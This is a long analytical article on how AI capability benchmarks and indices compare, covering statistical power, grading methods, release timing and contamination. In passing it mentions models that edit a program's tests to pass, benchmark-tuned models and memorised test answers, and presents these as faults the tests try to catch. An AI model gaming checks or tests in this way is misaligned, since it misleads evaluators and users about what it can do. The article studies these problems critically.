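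The comparison depends on M. If M scored 20% on the new test only because of a poor harness, and would have scored 30% with a better one, correcting the score would shrink B's lead over both other models by 2.7 points. Real data sets have many linking models, so one bad run matters less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few scores link those tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with the published index.

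The example also takes the slopes as given, but three models wouldn't provide enough data to estimate them. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, and its current method produces a range of plausible values for each. A model's published score is the average of the plausible values for its capability, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about its capability.

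The scores don't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is, so Epoch AI anchors the index by setting two models' values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GDPval-AA's ratings need only one anchor. The original GPT-4 is at about 126 on Epoch AI's index, about 24 points below GPT-5.

### Few of the tests resemble paid work

The index draws on many kinds of test, few of them economically grounded. Ho and colleagues mention exam questions, advanced mathematics, common-sense puzzles and software repair, among others. Epoch AI looks for economically valuable benchmarks, but also for diverse and widely used ones. Scores must be between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo ratings such as those of GDPval-AA.

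A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

The index can also rank products differently from a test of office work. It places GPT-5.5 Pro 3 points above GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro 2 points above GPT-5.4, but both Pro versions scored slightly below the standard ones on GDPval. The GDPval differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give a firm that writes reports and spreadsheets no good evidence for buying the Pro version.

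Compared with the task suites, the index mainly adds coverage. GDPval's launch included one model from each of OpenAI's rivals, and METR has gaps in every developer's record, while Epoch AI has scores for nearly all the important releases since 2023. Epoch AI can add new models without anyone grading deliverables. Readers can also use the index to check whether a model's result on one suite is unusual for its general ability. The index's scores track at least one measure of longer work, since Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

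A single number can't show each model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it led the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on mathematics as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. In software, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Adding mathematics tests to the general index would therefore help Astra, and adding software tests would help Fable 5.1.

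Other indices combine different tests. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index but was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first in 3D design and scientific research workflows, but behind Fable 5.2 in physics and factual knowledge. Neither index is wrong about which model leads, because there is no agreed list of the abilities that make up "general capability".

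Faults in the underlying scores also affect the index. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions, but the scores it collects from elsewhere usually come from different harnesses. Some come from developers, who may report only the tests on which their models did well. Epoch AI relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards to limit that bias, since both publish results whether they are good or bad.

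### Three developers since 2024

The table shows each developer's highest-scoring released model at five dates, using scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| By the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.2 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version), 134.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 |
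| June 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Claude Opus 4, 143.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 |

Which developer improved fastest depends on the starting date. From June 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI gained about 33 points and Anthropic about 32. From December 2024, OpenAI gained 19 and Anthropic 28. Starting in December makes OpenAI look slow because OpenAI had just released o1, one of the first models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's first such model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored within a point of o1.

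The intervals show which differences in the last row are reliable. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 159.0 to 164.9. If the errors were independent, the gap between them could be anywhere from 3.6 points in OpenAI's favour to 5.1 in Anthropic's. The true range is probably narrower, because both models share the uncertainty about how far the whole top of the scale lies above GPT-5, but it probably still includes zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's deficit of nearly 8 points is too large for this kind of error to explain.

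Google's line is flat from February to July 2026 partly because of which models it released. Its later Gemini models in that period were all Flash models, and none scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which immediately ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Seventeen changes of lead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

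Those figures count models, so they include cases where a company's new model replaced its own earlier one in first place. OpenAI did this in 8 of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's September table, so a buyer who always switched to the leading model would have changed suppliers only 9 times. Measured by the days between releases, OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic for about 15%, and Google for about 5%.

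Some of the changes in the lead were also too small to trust. Four of the new leaders beat the previous leader by less than a point, and GPT-5 Pro's margin over GPT-5 was 0.3.

New data can reverse margins of that size. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Another Epoch AI table from mid-2026 has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, and the September table has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Between those two tables, Fable 5's score rose by 1.5 points, while the score of Meta's Muse Spark fell by 2.

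As in GDPval-AA, scores can shift without new tests, because Epoch AI fits them all together. The method also seems to have changed between the two tables. The earlier table gives GPT-5 its own interval, which the current method can't do because it fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150. Scores used to track a developer's progress should therefore come from one edition of the table.

### How a gap in points becomes a gap in months

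An index point has no everyday meaning, so Epoch AI and others often convert gaps into time. The calculation divides the gap by the speed of the frontier:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 equaled 1.6 or 1.7 months of progress at the recent rates, or three months at the pace before April 2024.

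That result is less exact than it looks. Lee gives whole numbers, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from just over 1 point to just under 3, or about one to two and a half months. Later re-estimation could move either score by another point or more. The trend is also uncertain, though this matters less here than the uncertainty in the gap. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the pace in 2025 converts to roughly 11 to 16 points a year on the current scale.

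The conversion also assumes that the trailing developer will keep improving at the frontier's average speed. But developers improve in jumps that come months apart, so the next release could close the whole gap or none of it. A lead of 1.7 months is best understood as the gap measured in months of typical progress, not as a prediction of when Anthropic would catch up.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

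Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the model. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. By the formula above, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of nearly seven months.

A model's lag behind the frontier can be measured by counting back to the date when a closed model first reached its score, or by dividing its current gap in points by the frontier's average rate of improvement. The two methods often disagree. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.0. The frontier had first passed that score five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro. But the best closed model on the day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 7.6 points higher, which is six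 and a half months at the trend rate. The first method gives a shorter lag here because the frontier barely moved between August and November 2025 and then rose quickly. Comparing published lags therefore requires knowing which method produced each one.

Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap. The seven-month figure and the four-month figure for open-weight models cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't show that Chinese models lag further behind than open-weight ones.

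Both lags could be underestimates. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would raise their scores without making them equally useful in practice.

The figures also apply only to the index's mix of tests. Moving from the general index to the software index changed the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the general rate. A four-month overall lag could therefore be much longer or shorter in a single field, such as cyberattacks or freelance design, so the lag in each field has to be measured separately.

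### What release dates hide

All of these lags are measured between release dates, but a developer may release a model to customers long after the model could do the work.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 twelve days later, on 9 June. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher, a gain that normally takes four months. The time between the releases clearly understates how long that progress took, because Anthropic already had a more capable model when it released Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos model, as The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* explains, and METR had put Mythos Preview on its chart in May.

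Governments and developers can also delay or limit access to a model, and a model that few people can test may never collect the four scores it needs to join the index. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to users whom the US government selected, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but Epoch AI's table dates the model to 9 July. The public couldn't yet use Gemini 4 Carbon when Google announced it and its first place on Artificial Analysis's index, as Zvi notes in *AI #192*. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

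Unreleased models don't appear in a developer's trajectory. OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so Artificial Analysis compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, while it compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. The Astra trajectory therefore shows one large step where OpenAI may have made two smaller ones.

The date of public access is the right one for a buyer, because customers can't use an unreleased model. But neither that date nor the other published data can show how far ahead a company is in its own laboratory, since developers may hold models back for different lengths of time.

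A model's name can be as misleading as its date. OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day. In Epoch AI's table, Sol scored 161.1, Terra 158.9 and Luna 156.2, a range equal to about four months of progress. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, which is 15 points below GPT-5.5 and 18 below GPT-5.5 Pro. Someone comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with "GPT-5.5" could therefore find Anthropic 14 points ahead if they used Instant, 1 point behind if they used GPT-5.5, or 4 points behind if they used Pro.

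Staggered releases cause the most common mistake, which is to compare developers just after one of them has launched a model. On 10 December 2025, Google's best model was Gemini 3 Pro, three weeks old, and OpenAI's was GPT-5 Pro. Google was 2.8 points ahead, or 2.4 months at the trend rate. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which put it ahead by 2 points, or 1.7 months. Two journalists writing a day apart could have reached opposite conclusions from correct figures. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, which widened Kimi K2.6's deficit from 7.6 points to 10.7.

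Averaging over a longer period removes most of this launch-day effect. If we take each developer's best released model on every day from August 2025 to July 2026 and average the scores in Epoch AI's September table, OpenAI is 3.3 points ahead of Anthropic and 4.0 ahead of Google. At 14 points a year, each lead amounts to about three months. But the average hides changes during the year. Anthropic trailed OpenAI by 5.6 points when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was level, or slightly ahead, by the following June.

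## Where the cases agree, where they differ, and how large a gap must be

This table compares the seven cases, counting AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test built around multi-week business projects, separately from GDPval-AA.

| Case | Run by | Source of tasks | Harness | Budget | Grader | Public | Older models rerun after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | Professionals' own past work | Differs by developer | Effort stated only for OpenAI's models | Professionals | 220 of 1,320 tasks | None reported |
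| GDPval-AA | Artificial Analysis | GDPval's public tasks | Stirrup for all | 250 turns | Panel of three AI judges | All tasks and the harness | Not stated; ratings refitted |
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | Projects built by industry experts | Stirrup for all | 500 turns | Two panels of three AI judges | A small example set | Not stated; ratings refitted |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mostly paid freelance projects | Claude Code or Codex, with additions | 24 hours and $50 ($150 for Fable 5) | Three people | 10 of 240 projects | None reported |
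| Agents' Last Exam | UC Berkeley and the RDI Foundation | Practitioners' completed projects | Differs by row | Five hours per task | Mostly code | 122 tasks in v1.1 | Some models scored on both sets |
| METR's time horizons | METR | Mostly software, machine learning and security problems | Chosen for each model on practice tasks | About six attempts per task | Code | About 15% of tasks | 14 of 33 models |
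| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | More than 40 other benchmarks | Differs by test | Differs by test | Differs by test | Code for the calculation | No; all scores refitted |

The cost of grading explains much of the last column. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety pay people to grade, and neither has reported rerunning an older model after changing the working conditions. METR and Agents' Last Exam grade mostly with code, and each has scored some models on both old and new task sets. So the tests whose grades come closest to a client's opinion are the weakest at tracking a developer's progress.

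Models must be rerun when the turn limit or the software changes, but not when only the rating calculation changes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the latest versions of GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase changed only how the company fits the ratings, so old deliverables remain usable. None of the seven cases combines human graders, the same harness for every model, and reruns of older models.

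### Whether the rankings agree

Two more sets of results help test whether different suites rank current models in the same order. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists. A Scale Labs overview page gives Remote Labor Index results for three models that are newer than Claude Fable 5 and that the index's own page didn't list. A dash below means these lists have no result for the model.

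| Model | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 (of 122 tasks) | GDPval-AA v2.1 (rating) | Remote Labor Index (of 240 projects) | ExpertCrowd-SWE (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 1866 | 51 | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | Not in the first 15 rows | 50 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1767 | 43 | 46.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 53 | 1856 | – | – |
| Muse Wonder | 47 | 1770 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 44 | 1746 | – | – |
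| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 1733 | – | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 is at or near the top in all four cases. Agreement about the models below it is harder to judge. Only five models have both an Agents' Last Exam score and a GDPval-AA rating, so a single model can change the result. The rank correlation between the two is −0.05, or practically none, across all five models, but 0.95 without Gemini 4 Carbon.

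Pairs that a test separates clearly are more informative. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, with an interval from 11.8 to 22.1. On GDPval-AA, which tests office work, Fable 5.1 is rated 1767 and Astra, if Artificial Analysis has rated it, no higher than 1730. Software is too broad a category to have a single ranking, however, because the order of these two models changes between software tests. Epoch AI's software index had Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra. On Snorkel AI's page, which lists the top three models on many benchmarks, Astra leads Fable 5.1 on one software test and trails it on another.

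The same is true of business work. Snorkel AI's page lists five tests of business processes, covering finance, underwriting, manufacturing, legal work and revenue operations, and they have four different leaders. No Anthropic model is in the top three on any of them, though the page doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 was tested.

### Why Gemini 4 Carbon was first on one list and 14th on another

Carbon passed the most tasks on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 but ranked 14th on the GDPval-AA list that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Four of the entries above it repeat other models at a second effort setting, so it ranked tenth among distinct models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was near the top of both lists.

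Chance accounts for part of this. Carbon's three-task lead over Kimi on Agents' Last Exam could easily be luck. If the two models' results differed on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 5.5 percentage points in Kimi's favour to 10.4 in Carbon's. But Kimi's 123-point lead on GDPval-AA is well outside its margin of error of about 36 points. Carbon roughly matches Kimi on Agents' Last Exam but would lose about two-thirds of its comparisons with Kimi on GDPval-AA, and that difference still needs explaining.

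The effort setting is unlikely to be the cause, because both lists show Carbon at "high". Self-preference among the AI judges would have the opposite effect, since one of the three judges is a Google model and none comes from Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

The harness may have contributed. Carbon moved from ALE-Claw to Stirrup between the two tests, and Kimi moved from its developer's own Kimi Code to Stirrup. Changing the harness can greatly affect a model's score. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks on Snorkel AI's page, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

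The benchmarks are also graded differently. Code checks most Agents' Last Exam answers against hidden references, while GDPval-AA's judges see whole documents and may reward good layout. Layout was a weakness of the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase. Finally, half of the 122 tasks on Agents' Last Exam are in computing and mathematics, engineering, or the physical and life sciences, whereas GDPval consists mostly of office documents. A model that calculates well but makes plain slides would have results like Carbon's.

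Running both models on Agents' Last Exam in Stirrup would show how much the harness matters. People could regrade a sample of the existing GDPval-AA files to test the judges. Comparing the models on the 19 business and finance tasks in Agents' Last Exam would help show how much the task mix matters, but 19 tasks are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### How many tasks it takes to separate two models

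Suppose two models have true pass rates near 45% that are 3 points apart, about the distance between first and fourth place on Agents' Last Exam v1.1. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If each model attempts its own random sample of tasks, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

tasks, where p is the pass rate and δ is the gap. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.45 and δ = 0.03, n is about 4,300.

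Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number. What matters then is d, the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the models differ on a fifth of the tasks, n is about 1,700 tasks, many more than the suites in this comparison contain. The next table gives the smallest gap that a suite of each size would detect 80% of the time, for pass rates near 45%.

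| Suite | Tasks | Smallest gap, separate samples | Smallest gap, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 21 points | 13 points |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | 18 points | 11 points |
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | 13 points | 8 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 13 points | 8 points |

AA-Briefcase publishes ratings instead of pass rates, so its row shows only the gap that a pass-or-fail test of that size could detect. The Remote Labor Index can detect somewhat smaller gaps than its row shows, because results vary less when pass rates are near 20%. It still can't separate its two leaders, because Claude Opus 5.5 completed only one more project than GPT-6 Astra. If one model passed and the other failed on a tenth of the projects, and the true gap were as small as the observed one, detecting it reliably would take about 45,000 projects.

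Partial credit and repeated attempts reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a gap. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses both, and the interval for the gap between its top two models implies that the difference in their scores on a single task has a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that much variation, about 700 tasks would be enough to detect a 3-point gap, which is less than half of 1,700 but still seven times the size of the benchmark.

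Vrdoljak and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The 95% intervals are ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when they allow for a different set of tasks, but ±0.4 to ±1.9 points when they allow only for rerunning the agents on the same tasks. A leaderboard that publishes only the narrower intervals will make its ranking look far more certain than it is.

### The luck of the leader

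These calculations apply to two models chosen in advance. The top model on a leaderboard is chosen for its high score, so that score is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck.

If ten equally good models attempted the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam v1.1, and any two of them got different results on a fifth of the tasks, the best score would on average be about 4 points above their shared true pass rate and 9 points above the worst score. The first ten rows of the actual leaderboard span 10.7 points. Those models probably aren't equally good, but much of their order could be luck.

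An evaluator can allow for this by demanding stronger evidence for each comparison. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 45. This raises the number of shared tasks needed to detect a 3-point gap from 1,700 to about 3,700. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared only the top model with each of the other six and used the less strict Holm method, which applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and progressively weaker corrections to the rest.

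A correction makes false claims rarer, but it doesn't remove the luck from the winner's score, as testing on new tasks does. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank when Agents' Last Exam changed its tasks. That would be expected if the lead was partly luck, but the new tasks might also have suited Astra better.

### Two tied models that solve different tasks

Each ExpertCrowd-SWE task is a request to change an existing program, written by an engineer who knows the code. The grader gives partial credit for what works, but caps the score if an essential requirement fails and gives zero for violations such as editing the program's tests.

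Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over Astra has a paired interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so the two are statistically tied. But they aren't interchangeable, because they often do well on different tasks. Their task scores have a correlation of 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differ by at least 40 points, with Opus ahead on 8 and Astra on 6. Weaker models also beat stronger ones on some tasks. On a task involving cancelled jobs in a task queue, Opus scored zero in all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 32.5% overall, scored 75.6%.

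If the differences between Opus and Astra are roughly normally distributed, a firm that always used the better model for each task would average about 77%, nearly 10 points more than with Opus alone. Knowing which tasks suit which model could therefore be worth far more than knowing which has the higher average. The firm would have to work this out from its own tasks, because a benchmark average doesn't show which model does better on which task.

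Which model looks better also depends on how many attempts the user can make. If only the best of five attempts counts, Opus leads by 80.9% to 71.4%. But a user who can't check the results needs a model that is right every time, and Astra got full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Four of those tasks were the same for both models, so Astra alone did this on 11 tasks and Opus alone on 5. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

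A small decision about how to treat attempts that reached the limit on steps or output may also have affected the ranking. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated these attempts, which happened 27 times with Opus and never with Astra. If each had counted as a zero instead of an average score, Opus would have lost 3.6 points, its entire lead.

### What human graders add

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI grading on the same answers. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on, and six models answered them. Two experts graded every answer with a checklist specific to the question and a general rubric scored from 1 to 5, and ranked the six answers to each question. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developer had no model in the test, then graded everything again.

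| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, AI judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the gaps between them. On the checklist, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points when the experts graded and by 9.9 when the judge did. The judge was also stricter than the experts with every model on the checklist, so Arnal and colleagues' conclusion that it overrates the best models holds only for the rubric.

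The Remote Labor Index's AI judge had a similar weakness, so the order of models on a leaderboard like GDPval-AA is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.34 between the two experts' preference rankings, so, ignoring ties, they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. The AI judge agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other, with a τ of 0.47. The judge's rankings may contain less random variation than one expert's do. This seems likelier than Arnal and colleagues' explanation, that the higher τ is an artefact of the judge's more spread-out scores, because τ depends only on order and stretching the scores can't raise it.

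Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of that variation, and the experts' rubric scores separate each model from the one ranked below it. About 140 questions would have been enough for 80% power. That is far fewer than 1,700 because rubric scores contain more information than pass-or-fail results and these models were further apart.

*EuroExec* also scored answers written by human experts, which met the benchmark's standard 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for Fable 5. This gap probably overstates the experts' advantage. The expert answers cover only 33 questions, and their writers also wrote the questions and helped set the checklists. On the general rubric, the experts scored 4.33, not far above Fable 5's 4.14.

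Each human expert needed about 5 hours to grade six answers, or 50 minutes per answer. With two graders per answer, using 1,700 pass-or-fail tasks to separate two models that are 3 points apart would take about 5,700 hours of grading. When models are this close, evaluators will have to use a grading method that takes less expert time or accept a tie.

### Contamination and training for the test

A model may score well because it has seen the answers. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software repair tasks, found that every frontier model tested could reproduce the published solution or exact problem details for some tasks. The Remote Labor Index carries a similar risk because some freelancers' finished work is online. Its evaluators block the known web addresses, but Brand and Burnham point out that other sites may host copies.

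A developer can also train a model on the kind of work in a test without using the test itself. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) trains models on simulated office work and then scores them on GDPval, Agents' Last Exam and three other benchmarks. This isn't cheating, and customers also benefit if the training teaches a model to check its spreadsheets.

Some evidence suggests that such gains carry over to other work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an open model trained on professional workflows improved on five outside evaluations, including two in software, although the training included no software tasks. The concern is gains that appear only on the familiar test. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks much lower on the private AA-Briefcase than on GDPval-AA, which may be an example, though there are other possible explanations.

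Test designers can introduce the opposite bias by selecting tasks that a particular model fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tried each task on Claude Opus 5 during development, then chose the final 100 for their difficulty to frontier models. *EuroExec* rewrote each question until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Other Claude models may share those weaknesses, so both tests could be slightly too hard on Anthropic's models. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 came first anyway, which suggests that any such bias was too small to hide their strengths.

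### Who can check a private test

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private protects against contamination, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Brand and Burnham could find GDPval's dead links because the tasks were public. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A later audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken. Faults like these can remain in a private benchmark for years if its owner doesn't look for them.

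With a private test, readers have to trust the owner, who may have a commercial interest in the results. For example, Toptal supplies engineers and publishes a benchmark on which AI often falls short of engineers' work. This doesn't show that the benchmark is biased, and the team released 24 tasks with their graders, but outsiders can't examine the other 76. Private tests also aren't completely private, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt.

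Comparing a model's score on a random public part of a test with its score on the private rest could reveal contamination, but this check is weak with small samples. For Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the difference between scores on the 24 public and 76 private tasks would have a margin of error of about 11 points. For GDPval's 220 public and 1,100 private tasks, it would be about 7 points for a model that wins half the time. The Remote Labor Index's ten public projects are too few for this check to be useful.

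Another option is for one organisation to own the tasks and another to run the tests. Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks made by Zapier, an automation company, and 120 made by Harvey, a legal AI company. It worked with Harvey on a revised version that checks every deliverable for invented facts. With this arrangement, two organisations know the tasks and either can notice a fault. Also publishing a random sample of the tasks would let everyone else check some of them, and would probably be the best compromise available.

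### From task scores to jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these tests wouldn't mean AI can do whole jobs. They reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work. In all three, the model receives one fixed request, works alone and hands in one set of results. An employee often has to find out what a client really wants, respond to feedback, and keep the company's policies and strategy in mind. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the relevant files, while an office worker has to find them among many others.

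They instead expect high scores to change how people work. AI would do more of the tasks, and people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. Coding agents have already had this effect on programmers.

*Agents' Last Exam* also starts from the gap between high benchmark scores and limited economic use, but attributes it largely to benchmarks that don't measure real workflows. Better tests may narrow the gap, but each task in *Agents' Last Exam* also has a fixed request and a reference answer, so a perfect score wouldn't answer Brand and Burnham's objection.

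The best reason to expect AI to do more than assist is the rise in completed projects on the Remote Labor Index, from 6 at its October 2025 launch to 51 with Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Safety says this trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". Freelancers sell complete projects, so a finished project is much closer to a whole job for them than for an employee. Brand and Burnham themselves consider the tidy briefs more realistic for freelance work.

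AI could also reduce demand for freelancers even if it fails at most projects. Suppose a client lets the model try every project first and hires a freelancer only when the result isn't good enough. If projects average 29 hours and the model succeeds at 21% of them, the client would need about 6 fewer hours of freelance work per project, assuming the successful projects are of average length. The index's evaluators took 11 minutes to check a deliverable. A client without a professional's version to compare it with would need longer, but the check would have to take hours to cancel the saving.

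This argument is convincing for work that clients can describe fully in advance and check quickly, but weaker for the rest of the economy. Better working conditions may explain some of the index's rise. More importantly, the index excludes work that requires talking to the client, so it can't show how fast AI is improving at the part of a job that Brand and Burnham consider missing.

People may also move to work where they keep an advantage. Import AI presents the economic question as a contest between growing AI capability and growing human comparative advantage, and a fixed set of projects can measure only the growth in AI capability. Tests that require an agent to question a client, handle changed instructions and revise its work over several weeks would be better evidence about whole jobs.
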